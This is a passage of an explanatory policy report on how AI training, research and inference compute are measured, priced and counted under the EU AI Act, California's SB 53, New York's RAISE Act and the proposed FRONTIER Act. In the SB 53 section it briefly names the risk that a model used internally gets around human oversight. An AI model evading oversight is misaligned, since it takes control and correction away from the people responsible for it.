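# Should compute-based regulation distinguish training, research experimentation and inference?

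## What AI companies use computing power for, and how it is counted

An AI language model is a very large set of numbers, called parameters. Developers build one by repeatedly adjusting those numbers until the model's output improves, which takes enormous amounts of arithmetic on specialised chips. The industry calls this arithmetic, and the chip time behind it, compute. Governments can use the amount of compute to identify the most powerful models before anyone has tested them. A developer takes on legal duties if it uses more than a set amount to train a model.

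AI companies do more with their chips than train the models their customers use. They also run experiments, many of which lead nowhere, and once they have a good model, they run it for paying customers and for their own engineers. Regulators could count all of this computing together, count only one part, or write different rules for different parts. Before choosing, they need to know what the parts are, and the boundaries between them are unclear.

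### One model from start to finish

The leading companies keep most of their compute records private, so the best public example is Olmo 3, a family of language models with 7 billion and 32 billion parameters. The Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit, released it in late 2025 along with the data, code and training logs. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes how the team trained the models, and *The Hidden Cost of Thinking* (Morrison, Smith and Strubell, 2026) adds up the chip time. The models are much smaller than flagship commercial ones, but commercial developers go through much the same stages.

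Training a 32-billion-parameter model takes weeks, so the team first tried out data and settings on smaller models, using a set of tests built to give clear results at that size. Morrison and colleagues count searches for good settings, failed runs and ablations as development. In an ablation, researchers remove one ingredient to find out how much it contributed. Development took about 6.85 million chip-hours, against 1.49 million for the runs that produced the released models. Research compute includes compute for development, for generating data, and for models that are never released.

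Next came pre-training, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes as feeding a model "massive amounts of diverse data". The Olmo team ran 5.5 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) through the larger model. At each position the model predicts the next token, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make the correct token more likely. This stage took 9.5 days on 512 Nvidia H100 chips and another 35 days on 1,024 of them. Two short stages then trained the model in the same way, one on text rich in maths and code and one on long documents.

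Post-training then turned a text predictor into something people could use. The team had the model imitate worked examples, trained it on pairs of better and worse answers, and finished with reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts a problem many times, a program scores the attempts, and the training software adjusts the parameters to make high-scoring attempts more likely. Pre-training and post-training together make up the final training run. For the 32-billion-parameter reasoning model, this run lasted 56 days on 1,024 chips, and Ettinger and colleagues put its cost at $2.75 million. That figure includes some experimentation, since the team ran each post-training stage several times with different settings. Final training runs and research compute together make up development compute, which is all the computing power a company uses to build models.

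Inference means running a model without changing its parameters. After a model is released, running it for customers is called serving, or external inference. The reasoning version of Olmo 3 writes out its working at length before it answers, so each answer uses more compute than one from the ordinary chat version. Inference scaling means getting better results from a trained model by using more compute each time it runs.

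### Running a model in order to train one

Reinforcement learning requires inference because the model must produce attempts before the training software can reward them. A reasoning model's attempts are long, averaging over 10,000 tokens for Olmo 3. The Olmo 3 team split the work between two groups of chips, a generator that produced the attempts and a trainer that updated the parameters. The generator used 87% of the energy in the post-training specific to the larger reasoning model. The trainer's chips sat idle about three-quarters of the time, waiting for the generator. Morrison and colleagues call the generator "functionally identical to large-scale inference deployment". Someone looking only at the chips would struggle to tell it from a service answering customers.

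Synthetic data, meaning training text that a model has written, raises the same problem. The Olmo 3 team spent some 4.9 million chip-hours generating it on a supercomputer with AMD chips. Morrison and colleagues leave those hours out of their development total because an hour on that chip provides much less computation than an hour on an H100. In the experiments of *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026), the data pipeline took between 19% and 27% of all chip-hours. The research group Epoch AI, in a newsletter post written with members of Google DeepMind's policy team, puts synthetic data generation for the small model phi-4 at about a quarter of its pre-training budget. OpenAI's GPT-4o, a stronger model, wrote that data.

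The same post describes two more uses of compute that the usual totals leave out. In distillation, a small student model learns to match the outputs of a large teacher model, and counting only the student's run omits the compute used to train and run the teacher. Reward models, which score attempts during reinforcement learning, also take compute to train and run. A model's training compute is the number of operations used to produce it, summed over the stages a rule chooses to count, so the total depends on the rule. The EU's AI Act counts the generation of synthetic data, for example, while the Biden administration's now-defunct executive order on AI did not.

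*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes a different division, in which companies log every chip-hour under research and development, external inference, internal inference or monitoring. Internal inference is running models for the company's own purposes, including coding agents, evaluations and the attempts generated in reinforcement learning. The same chip-hour can therefore belong to both a final training run and internal inference, so a company has to choose one category or count it twice. Serving customers can also contribute to training, and the paper has a separate category for external inference whose outputs are later used in training.

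Exempting "inference" from a rule is therefore risky unless the rule specifies whose inference is exempt and for what purpose. Without those limits, the exemption would cover most of the chip time in Olmo 3's reinforcement learning.

### Operations, chip-hours and dollars

Legal thresholds usually come in FLOP, floating-point operations, each a single addition or multiplication. (FLOP/s, operations per second, is a speed.) Anyone who knows a model's size and the length of its training can estimate the total. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) gives the standard approximation:

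training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

Running a token through the model takes about two operations per parameter, a multiplication and an addition, and learning from that token takes about four more. For the larger Olmo 3 model, 6 operations × 32 billion parameters × 5.5 trillion tokens comes to roughly 1.1×10²⁴ operations.

The count for reinforcement learning needs an extra term, because the model has to generate each token before it can learn from it. *Training Foundation Models with a Single Algorithm* (2026) therefore counts 8 operations per parameter for each token of an attempt. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* also counts a pass through a frozen reference copy of the model, for a total of about 10, so two careful teams could report totals about a quarter apart for the same reinforcement learning.

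Companies' own systems record computing use in chip-hours, which need a common unit because an hour on an old chip and an hour on a new one provide different amounts of computing. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) converts everything to H100-equivalents by comparing each chip's rated speed on 8-bit numbers with the H100's 1,979 trillion operations a second. The H100 runs at about half that speed on the 16-bit numbers common in training, so a "peak speed" means little without its number format. The conversion holds up reasonably well in practice. Epoch AI gets 1.74 million H100-equivalents from the 1.9 gigawatts of power that OpenAI disclosed for the end of 2025, and 1.64 million from OpenAI's reported cloud bill.

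How to calculate the dollar cost of computing power depends on whether the developer rents or owns the chips. A developer that rents pays an hourly price, recently around $2 for an H100. For a developer that owns its chips, one can spread the purchase price over their working life and add the cost of electricity. Epoch AI has estimated the cost of frontier training runs both ways, and warns that the rental method overstates the cost of many of them because their developers owned the hardware.

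Denain and Wu (2026), in *Final training runs account for a minority of R&D compute spending*, an analysis for Epoch AI, join the three units in one formula:

cost = FLOP ÷ (peak FLOP/s × utilisation × 3,600) × price per chip-hour

The 3,600 converts seconds to hours. Utilisation is the fraction of a chip's rated speed that goes into useful arithmetic. It is never close to 100%, because chips spend much of their time moving data or waiting for other chips. *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) uses the same method on a small scale to estimate that training a 4-billion-parameter model on 320 billion tokens costs about $26,000, assuming older chips at 40% utilisation and $1.50 an hour.

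A more consequential number to price is 10²⁶ FLOP. California's frontier AI law, SB 53, uses it as a threshold, and Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, put most of the Claude models that Anthropic released in 2026 at or below it. Denain and Wu take 9.89×10¹⁴ FLOP/s as the peak speed. With a price of $2 an hour, the cost of 10²⁶ FLOP depends heavily on utilisation:

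| Utilisation | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 94 million | $187 million |
| 15% | 187 million | $374 million |
| 5% | 562 million | $1.1 billion |
| 1% | 2.8 billion | $5.6 billion |

Denain and Wu assume that chips run at 15% to 35% of their peak performance during pre-training. At their price range of $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, 10²⁶ FLOP of pre-training would cost between $120 million and $560 million. Even the higher figure is small compared with the nearly $10 billion that Anthropic spent on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026 (Josh You, *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*).

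For reinforcement learning they assume a much lower utilisation, because generating text one token at a time uses chips inefficiently. Their article is inconsistent about the figure, giving 5% to 20% in the main text and 1% to 10% in the appendix. Olmo 3 allows a rough check on both assumptions. Pre-training the larger model took about 1.05 million H100-hours for 1.1×10²⁴ operations, which implies a utilisation of 28%, well within the assumed range. For the reasoning version, the trainer processed 18.7 billion tokens in reinforcement learning, or about 5×10²¹ FLOP at 8 operations per parameter per token. Preference tuning and reinforcement learning together used some 97,000 chip-hours, which implies a utilisation between 1% and 2%. This estimate is crude, since it counts the preference tuning's hours as reinforcement learning, and a company with better engineering may achieve much higher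 utilisation. Still, it suggests that the appendix range is safer and that 5% is not pessimistic.

This last part of Olmo 3's training was about 9% the size of pre-training when measured in chip-hours, but about 0.5% when measured in operations.

A limit in FLOP and a limit in dollars can cover different projects. Suppose a company spends $187 million on reinforcement learning at 5% utilisation, starting from a model it already has. It gets about 1.7×10²⁵ operations, a sixth of the 10²⁶ that the same money would buy in pre-training at 30%. A limit of $187 million would cover both projects, while a limit of 10²⁶ FLOP would cover only the pre-training. If a company instead builds a model with 8×10²⁵ FLOP of pre-training and 2×10²⁵ of reinforcement learning at the same utilisation rates, reinforcement learning accounts for a fifth of the operations but about 60% of the $375 million cost.

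Dollar figures also include spending on waste. Denain and Wu point out that experiments tend to use chips less efficiently than final runs do, because of failed jobs, debugging and gaps between runs, so research looks larger in dollars than in operations. A rule written in dollars also loosens without anyone amending it as chips improve, because a fixed budget buys twice the operations when a new chip does twice the arithmetic for the same hourly price. Cheaper chips don't affect a FLOP figure, but both measures are affected by algorithmic progress, meaning improvements in method that reach the same capability with less compute.

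### Three jobs for a compute figure

What a compute count must get right depends on its use. The most familiar use is as a threshold, a number above which a legal duty, or a presumption that a model is risky, applies. Epoch AI and its DeepMind co-writers argue that a threshold should identify the models that deserve scrutiny, without having to predict exactly what they can do. Training compute suits this purpose because a developer roughly knows it before training starts, an auditor can check it afterwards, and it is comparable across companies. The measure can be somewhat crude when the consequence of crossing the threshold is closer examination.

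Compute figures can also inform the public. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published in September 2026, proposes how a company divides its compute as one of three indicators that would let outsiders follow what happens inside. The relevant figure is the allocation share, the fraction of a company's total compute that goes to one use. The total must include everything, even idle chips, which makes it easier to count in chip-hours than in FLOP. Dean and Larsen suggest a new disclosure every two weeks.

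Limits on what a company may do place the heaviest demands on how compute is counted. Proposals for such limits usually aim at pacing, which means deliberately slowing the development of more capable AI. The think tank IFP, for example, suggests that if automated AI research crosses a set level of risk, policy would push companies to move resources out of it, either into inference and new applications or into making further automation safer. A single total for the whole company would be useless here because it would not show whether resources had moved. A limit also gives companies far more reason to relabel work than a published statistic does, and Dean and Larsen say that their basic logging method would not be robust enough to verify a slowdown without extra auditing.

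How to count the computing power a model uses to generate attempts during reinforcement learning depends on what the count is for. Under a training threshold, the FLOP formulas add it to that model's total, of which it is a very small part. In a public disclosure along the lines of Dean and Larsen's, it counts as internal inference and may be a large item. Under a cap on research, it would have to count as research, because otherwise a company could continue the part of reinforcement learning that uses the most chips by calling it inference.

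## How much goes to research, to final training runs and to customers

Few companies have published enough about their compute spending for outsiders to break it down. Where they have, final training runs account for between a tenth and a quarter of spending on development compute, which company accounts usually call R&D compute. Serving customers accounts for between a twentieth and a half of all compute spending.

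| Company and period | Development compute | Serving customers | Serving as share of both | Final runs as share of development |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2024 | $5 billion | $1.8 billion | 26% | 9.6% |
| OpenAI, 2025 | about half the total | about half the total | about 50% | unknown |
| Anthropic, 2025 | $4.1 billion | $2.7 billion | 40% | unknown |
| Anthropic, January–June 2026 | most of $8.9 billion | under $3 billion | under a third | unknown |
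| MiniMax, January–September 2025 | $142 million | $38 million | 21% | 22.6% |
| Z.ai, January–June 2025 | $183 million | $9 million | 5% | 12.3% |

Every row mixes company records with assumptions. The final-run shares for MiniMax and Z.ai each cover a full year, which is longer than the period covered by the rest of their rows.

### Final training runs

The OpenAI figures for 2024 come from documents that the company showed investors in September of that year and that journalists later saw. The documents list $3 billion for training compute, $1.8 billion for inference and $1 billion for research compute "amortized over multiple years". This means that OpenAI spread the research cost over several years' accounts and charged $1 billion of it to 2024. Epoch AI assumed a two-year spread, which makes the full research cost $2 billion and development compute (training plus research) $5 billion.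 A three-year spread would raise development compute to $6 billion. Epoch AI adds training and research together because nobody outside OpenAI knows where the company draws the line between them.

Epoch AI then estimated that the final runs cost roughly $480 million, of which about $390 million went to GPT-4.5. For that model it estimated the cost of the cluster directly instead of counting FLOP, using satellite images of a Microsoft data centre in Arizona and an outside estimate. It assumed 40,000 to 100,000 H100 chips running for 90 to 165 days at $1.50 to $3 per chip-hour, and the $390 million comes from the middle of those ranges. The rest of the total covers smaller items and is guesswork. For the reasoning models o1 and o3, for instance, Epoch AI assumed that the extra training took between 1% and 30% of the compute used to train the underlying model.

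Even if every input to the GPT-4.5 estimate were at the top of its range, the model would have cost about $1.2 billion, and final runs would still be only about a quarter of development compute. The overall totals are harder to check because the documents included a projection for the last quarter of 2024. Epoch AI's main check is that $1.8 billion of inference spending and $3.7 billion of revenue imply a margin of about 50%, which is plausible.

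MiniMax and Z.ai, two Chinese developers, had to publish their spending to list in Hong Kong in January 2026. Denain and Wu took each company's spending on development compute from the listing documents: $141 million for MiniMax in the year to September 2025, and $216 million for Z.ai in the year to June 2025. They compared each total with the cost of the final training runs for the models the company released over a period starting one quarter later, because developers pay for research months before a release. They calculated the cost of those runs by applying the cost formula to published or estimated operation counts, and repeated the calculation 50,000 times with different prices and utilisation rates to see how much the result varied.

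MiniMax's 22.6% share depends heavily on Hailuo 02, a video model whose training compute Denain and Wu had to estimate. Their 90% interval for its cost runs from $5 million to $51 million. Without the Hailuo models, MiniMax's share falls to 12.2%, but that figure is too low because the total still includes the research that went into Hailuo.

The time periods also look doubtful. A separate Epoch AI breakdown of company spending puts MiniMax's development compute at $142 million for the first nine months of 2025, slightly more than Denain and Wu give for twelve months that include those nine. Both figures can be right only if MiniMax spent almost nothing in late 2024. For Z.ai, the two analyses imply $33 million in the second half of 2024 and $183 million in the next six months, a steep but possible increase. If MiniMax's true twelve-month total is larger, its final-run share is lower than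 22.6%. Z.ai's share is probably a little too high as well, since its total covers fees to outside suppliers but not the servers it owns.

For Olmo 3, the runs that produced the released models took 18% of the chip-hours that Morrison and colleagues counted, excluding synthetic data.

All the company figures are shares of spending. Shares of operations would differ because experiments use chips less efficiently than final runs, though Denain and Wu don't estimate by how much. OpenAI spent about $9.40 on other development for every dollar on final runs, so final runs did half of its development arithmetic only if each dollar spent on them yielded 9.4 times as many useful operations as a dollar spent on other development. The corresponding ratio is 7.1 for Z.ai and 3.4 for MiniMax.

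Final runs would make up half of OpenAI's operations only if they were nine times as efficient as its other work, which seems implausible. The equivalent figure for MiniMax is 3.4, which is less implausible because Denain and Wu's utilisation rates range from 1% for some reinforcement learning to 35% for the best pre-training. If final runs were twice as efficient as everything else, they would make up about 18% of operations at OpenAI, 22% at Z.ai and 37% at MiniMax. It is therefore safer to call final runs a minority of compute at OpenAI, in either unit, than at MiniMax.

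Denain and Wu also tried to explain why the shares differ. A company behind the frontier can copy what the leaders have found, so it should need fewer experiments and put more of its money into final runs. MiniMax fits this explanation. Anthropic has said that MiniMax extracted over 13 million exchanges from Claude to train on them. Z.ai doesn't fit, because its share is close to OpenAI's. Denain and Wu call the evidence inconclusive because it covers three companies and has wide error bars.

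A more basic problem for regulating frontier developers is that the sample includes only one, OpenAI, and its figure is for 2024. OpenAI's total compute spending rose from $6.8 billion in 2024 to $16.3 billion in 2025, and it plans to spend about $50 billion in 2026. The final-run share also depends on what a company releases. If a developer trains a very large model and shelves it, the entire run counts as research, and the share drops without any change in how the company works.

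Anthropic's accounts allow a rough check on a second frontier company. Anthropic spent at least $4.5 billion on development compute in the first half of 2026, if "most" of its $8.9 billion bill means more than half. Kaplan says most of its 2026 models did not exceed 10²⁶ FLOP. Pre-training at that level costs $560 million at the top of Denain and Wu's price range, so $4.5 billion would have paid for eight such runs. This makes it hard to explain how final runs could be a large share of Anthropic's development spending. It doesn't prove that the share is small, because Anthropic may have trained larger models that it did not release, and reinforcement learning costs more per operation.

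### Serving customers

The inference share of compute spending rose at OpenAI and fell at the only other company with more than one year of figures. OpenAI's share went from about a quarter in 2024 to roughly half in 2025, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026). Half of its $16.3 billion compute bill for 2025 is about $8 billion, so its spending on inference rose more than fourfold in a year, while its spending on development rose by roughly 60%.

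The share of Anthropic's compute spending that went to serving customers fell between 2025 and the first half of 2026. For 2025, Epoch AI relied on press reports of Anthropic's December projections, which put model training at $4.1 billion and gross margin at 40% on $4.5 billion of revenue. Epoch AI treated the remaining 60% of revenue, $2.7 billion, as the cost of inference. The 2026 figures come from a better source, the share-sale prospectus (*Form S-1*, 2026) that Anthropic filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October. It lists $8.945 billion of "compute and infrastructure" expense for January to June, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing (2026) reports in *Anthropic's IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* that most of that expense went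 to research and development and, by estimate, less than a third went to serving customers.

On these numbers, Anthropic spent about 60 cents on inference for each dollar of revenue in 2025 and under 19 cents in early 2026. Cheaper inference and better-paying customers could explain much of that fall, but some of it may be an accounting effect. The 2025 inference figure is probably too high because it comes from a gross margin, which subtracts more than the cost of chip time.

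The prospectus supports the older press reports on total compute spending. *Anthropic*, a profile by the private-company research firm Sacra, puts compute and infrastructure expense at $4.381 billion for the first nine months of 2025. Subtracting that from the $6.8 billion the press reported for the whole year leaves about $2.4 billion for the last quarter, which is consistent with the roughly $3.4 billion spent in the first quarter of 2026.

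Spending has grown quickly since. Sacra puts it at $18.808 billion for the first nine months of 2026, 4.3 times the figure for the same period of 2025. The third quarter accounted for $9.863 billion of that, more than the first half of the year. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* estimates that spending has grown about fourfold a year from $433 million in 2023, compared with threefold for OpenAI.

Measuring in dollars exaggerates the latest jump. Anthropic's profit margin shrank in the third quarter, which it blamed mainly on $5 billion of short-term compute, half the quarter's bill, that cost more than its usual supply. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that the company also returned to an operating loss. When a company rents expensive chips at short notice to keep up with customers, inference takes a larger share of its spending even if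 the division of its chip-hours stays the same.

The table's figures for the two companies are hard to compare because the companies account differently for models sold through Amazon, Google or Microsoft. Anthropic pays for the chips that run Claude on those companies' cloud services and books all the revenue. Epoch AI estimates that these chips make up about 10% of Anthropic's compute. Until 2026, Microsoft paid for the chips that ran OpenAI's models on its cloud service and OpenAI booked only 20% of the revenue, so OpenAI's inference figures exclude that cost. Epoch AI thinks that Microsoft's chips running OpenAI models may amount to as much as a quarter of OpenAI's own fleet. Counting them would raise OpenAI's inference share for 2025 from about 50% to as much as 60%.

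### Inside the research budget

Company accounts don't break down "research and development" any further, but Anthropic has published more detail for a single week. In its September post on measuring the pace of AI development, it estimated that safety work took about 6% of its AI development compute between 13 and 20 July 2026, and AI-driven research and development about 12%. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports both numbers.

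Both figures are fractions of development compute, so they are smaller as fractions of the company's total compute. If development took two-thirds of the total that week, safety work took about 4% of it and AI-driven research about 8%. The two figures may also overlap, since an AI agent running a safety experiment seems to belong to both. Neither figure shows final training runs separately. One large training run starting or finishing can change the proportions, so the 6% for safety work, measured over a single week, could be well above or below the company's average for the year.

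The 12% is probably the less stable number. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that OpenAI researchers' use of coding agents, valued at the prices customers pay, has recently doubled about every month. Those prices include a profit margin, so this measures usage better than cost. If Anthropic's researchers are doing anything similar, a July figure for AI-driven research went out of date within weeks.

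### Companies whose totals are themselves estimates

For the other large developers the public record is thinner. Epoch AI estimates how much computing capacity each of the five leading American developers had at the end of 2025, in H100-equivalents:

| Developer | Middle estimate | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1,743,000 | 1,251,000–2,185,000 |
| Google DeepMind | 1,583,000 | 1,008,000–2,549,000 |
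| Anthropic | 1,190,000 | 842,000–1,717,000 |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 996,000 | 606,000–1,638,000 |
| SpaceXAI | 615,000 | 551,000–700,000 |

The method works best for OpenAI, the only one of the five to have disclosed its capacity over time as electrical power. OpenAI reported 0.2 gigawatts at the end of 2023, 0.6 at the end of 2024 and 1.9 at the end of 2025. Epoch AI divides the power added each year among Nvidia's chips according to each type's share of the power drawn by chips Nvidia had recently sold. For example, if OpenAI added 100 megawatts and Nvidia had recently sold equal numbers of a 1,500-watt chip and a 1,000-watt chip, Epoch AI would assign 60 megawatts to the first and 40 to the second. It then works out how many of each chip that power could run and converts them to H100-equivalents. Most of the uncertainty is about whether "1.9 gigawatts" covers only the computers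 or the whole building, including cooling, and how long chips take to go from sale to use.

In a memo to its own investors, OpenAI guessed that Anthropic had 1.4 gigawatts of capacity, about three-quarters of OpenAI's. Yet Anthropic's reported cloud bill for 2025 was only 42% of OpenAI's. Epoch AI offers several explanations, including that Anthropic added most of its capacity late in the year and that it uses cheaper chips from Amazon and Google. Epoch also has some physical evidence, estimating that the Indiana campus Amazon built for Anthropic held about 700,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips by the end of 2025, equivalent to about 470,000 H100s.

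Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs belong to companies that own huge numbers of chips and use many of them for other things, such as choosing which advertisements to display. Epoch AI has to guess how much of this compute goes to each AI lab, and it acknowledges that the boundary is blurry. Its range for DeepMind is so wide that the lab could have had more compute than OpenAI or much less.

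None of this shows what the chips were doing, because a data centre can draw the same power whether it is training a model or answering customers. Outsiders need financial accounts to find out, and even those don't always help. OpenAI's audited statement for 2025 reached the public through the writer Ed Zitron, and the Financial Times verified it. According to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, it records costs of $34 billion, close to half of which went to Microsoft. Knowing the supplier doesn't show whether the chips ran experiments or ChatGPT.

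SpaceX, which now runs the AI developer formerly called xAI, has also published a prospectus, but its total can mislead because it rents computing capacity to other AI developers. Anthropic agreed to pay it $1.25 billion a month through 2029 for access to its supercomputers (SiliconANGLE, 2026), and Google also rents capacity from it. Counting all of SpaceX's data centres as its own AI work would overstate what it spends on building models, and would count some chips twice if they were also counted under Anthropic.

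## What today's laws and proposed agreements count

A law with a compute threshold must set a number and specify which computing counts toward it. The second choice gets less attention but can matter just as much. A developer might use 7×10²⁵ operations on pre-training, 2×10²⁵ on post-training, 1.5×10²⁵ on writing synthetic text, and 8×10²⁵ on experiments and one large run that it abandons. Its total is 9×10²⁵ if the law counts only pre-training and post-training, 1.05×10²⁶ with the synthetic text, and 1.85×10²⁶ with everything. The developer would fall below a threshold of 10²⁶ on the first count and exceed it on the other two, though no law in force uses the widest count.

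### Europe's count

The EU's AI Act treats a general-purpose model as posing a systemic risk once its cumulative training compute passes 10²⁵ operations, unless its provider can show otherwise. The provider must then test the model for dangerous behaviour, reduce the risks it finds, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. It must also notify the European Commission within two weeks of the model passing the threshold, or of learning that the model will. These duties have applied since August 2025.

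The Act's preamble describes the total as the compute used for every activity meant to improve a model before release, such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning. Under the Commission's July 2025 guidelines, a developer counts the compute it uses to generate synthetic data, unless the data is publicly available. The developer excludes evaluations, because they measure a model without improving it, and also excludes exploratory research and failed runs. Most research compute therefore stays outside the European total, as does the compute used to serve a model after release.

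Under the guidelines, a company that adapts someone else's model takes on a provider's duties only if its changes use more than a third of the compute that went into training the original. For a model trained with 3×10²⁵ operations, that threshold is 10²⁵ operations.

Developers may estimate their totals from the chips they used and how long they ran them, or from the model's size and the amount of data, as long as the error stays within 30%. A developer that reports 9×10²⁴ operations, just under the threshold, may have actually used 1.17×10²⁵. That is a wide margin for a rule with a strict threshold, but it is about as wide as it needs to be, given how much the counting methods' results differ for reinforcement learning.

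### The American line at 10²⁶

President Biden's Executive Order 14110 introduced a threshold of 10²⁶ operations into American policy in October 2023. It required developers to report models above that threshold to the government, or above 10²³ operations if trained mainly on biological sequence data. Owners of computing clusters capable of 10²⁰ operations a second had to report them too. The order did not list which stages of development counted toward a model's total. President Trump revoked it in January 2025.

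California's legislature passed SB 1047 in 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September. The bill would have covered a model only if training took more than 10²⁶ operations and cost more than $100 million. At the prices Denain and Wu assume, a pre-training run of that size costs at least $120 million, so the cost test would have excluded almost no models until computing got cheaper. Fine-tuning had separate thresholds of 3×10²⁵ operations and $10 million. The bill would also have put duties on compute providers and auditors, as CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* notes, whereas its successors regulate only developers.

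California's SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, defines a "frontier model" as one that a developer trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. That total includes the original training run and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification by the developer, according to the definition reprinted by Counsel Stack.

This total accumulates across a model's successive versions. Suppose a company pre-trains a base model with 6×10²⁵ operations and then releases three updates, each adding 1.5×10²⁵ operations of reinforcement learning to the previous version. The third update brings the total to 1.05×10²⁶, so the company now has a frontier model without having started a new pre-training run.

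The definition is less clear in some cases. Experiments before the main run seem to fall outside it, because they are neither the original run nor a modification of the resulting model. Synthetic data is a closer call, because the developer must count computing "for" the original training run, and a lawyer could argue that this includes generating the training text. However, the preceding sentence in the definition refers more narrowly to the computing power with which the developer trained the model. A company that fine-tunes one base model in five ways and releases only the best version could also dispute whether the computing for the other four counts toward the total.

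To count as a frontier developer in California, a company must itself have used, or intend to use, that much computing power. A start-up that downloads someone else's frontier model and fine-tunes it with little computing power doesn't qualify. But because intention is enough, a company can come under the law on the day its training run begins.

The version of New York's RAISE Act that the legislature passed in June 2025 combined a threshold of 10²⁶ operations with a $100 million cost test. It also covered some models distilled from frontier models if the distillation cost more than $5 million, regardless of how much compute it used. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after the legislature agreed to amend it. The 2026 amendments brought it largely into line with California's law, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027.

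South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, leaves the threshold to a decree, which sets it at 10²⁶ operations of cumulative training compute. The rules tied to this threshold apply only if the system also uses the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. The government promised not to impose fines for at least the first year.

### The FRONTIER Act

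US Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, introduced the main federal bill in July 2026. LegiScan's *US HB9925* lists it as pending before the House Committee on Energy and Commerce. The bill would replace the transparency, auditing and incident-reporting provisions of the California and New York laws, and of a similar Illinois law, SB 315, with a national standard. It grew out of a broader discussion draft, the Great American AI Act. According to the Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal*, that draft added a revenue test for frontier developers and would have blocked state laws on model development for three years.

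The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses California's threshold of 10²⁶ operations and most of its counting rule. The text posted by Rep. Lori Trahan's office misprints the threshold as "10✖26", which is 260 operations, but the office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) gives it as 10²⁶.

The phrase "substantial modification" creates a subtler drafting problem. The bill counts the compute used for such modifications toward a model's total, but defines them as significant changes in how a developer deploys a model, such as releasing its weights (the model's parameters) or adding a feature. Releasing weights takes almost no compute. The definition makes sense for deciding when a company must publish a new risk report, but much less sense for adding up compute. Further training still counts, because the clause names fine-tuning and reinforcement learning separately.

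The bill counts research compute by what developers spend on it. Its stricter tiers apply to developers that spend heavily on AI development over three years, and its list of development spending includes experiments and evaluations but not serving customers.

The bill would also let a new official in the Commerce Department raise the compute threshold but never lower it. But the official would have to choose the level that best covers models posing catastrophic risk and consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances reduce the compute needed to build a given model, so on their own they are a reason to lower the threshold. The European Commission can raise or lower its threshold. In California, the state's technology department will recommend changes each year, starting in 2027, but the legislature has to make them.

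The table compares the rules. None of them counts the compute used to run a finished model toward that model's total, whether the users are customers or the company's own staff. The column on internal use shows only whether a developer has duties related to that use.

| Law or bill | Status in December 2026 | Threshold | Synthetic data in the total? | Experiments and discarded runs in the total? | Duties on internal use? |
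|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | 10²⁵ | Yes, unless publicly available | No | Yes, with narrow exceptions |
| California SB 53 | In force | 10²⁶ | Unclear | Experiments no, abandoned fine-tuning unclear | Yes, for large developers |
| New York RAISE Act | Starts 1 January 2027 | 10²⁶ | Largely as in California | Largely as in California | Largely as in California |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | In force, fines on hold | 10²⁶, plus other tests | Not itemised in the decree | Not itemised in the decree | No separate rule |
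| FRONTIER Act | In House committee | 10²⁶ | Unclear | Only as spending, in the higher tiers | Yes |

### Whether the laws ignore inference

*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) argues that compute regulation covers only training. It compares the EU AI Act, Executive Order 14110 and Britain's non-statutory code, labels each "silent" on inference, and concludes that no existing regime imposes obligations on inference. This claim is too strong for Europe and does not hold for California, which the comparison leaves out.

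Generating synthetic data is inference, and in Europe a developer must add it to the compute total. For a model that relies on synthetic data as heavily as phi-4 did, this could decide whether the developer exceeds the threshold. California's total also includes some inference because it counts reinforcement learning, where generating the attempts takes about a quarter of the operations.

SB 53 also regulates what happens after training. Frontier developers with annual revenue above $500 million must publish a framework explaining how they manage catastrophic risk from using their models internally, including the risk that a model gets around human oversight. They must also send California's Office of Emergency Services a summary of their assessments of that risk, by default every three months. These duties cover inference within the company, such as when an engineer uses a model to work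 on the company's own code.

The FRONTIER Act would go further by requiring large developers to report catastrophic risks from internal use and allowing the Secretary of Commerce to suspend a model's internal use for up to 90 days at a time after finding an imminent catastrophic risk. Ansari acknowledges that the EU's AI Act covers systems that a company uses only internally, with narrow exceptions, although nobody has worked out in detail what that requires for a running model.

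Ansari is right about triggers, since no law in the table imposes a duty because a company used a certain amount of inference. Europe comes closest, because it can designate models that fall below 10²⁵ operations. The criteria for designation include the number of users, which is a rough measure of how much a model is served. The Commission presumes that a model has a large impact on the European market once 10,000 registered business users in the Union have access to it.

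A developer can stay under the training compute threshold and compensate by running the model for longer. Ansari cites earlier work by Pistillo and Villalobos that lists this route and three others: fine-tuning a smaller model, reusing parts of existing models, and expanding an existing model. California's cumulative total partly closes those three routes when one company does all the training, but closes none of them when a second company starts from a model that someone else trained. It also would not capture a feature that let a finished model think for ten times as long before answering. Under the FRONTIER Act's odd definition, such a feature might count as a substantial modification, but the total would include only the compute used to make the change, not the extra compute used when the feature runs.

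### Anthropic's draft bill and the dispute over 10²⁵

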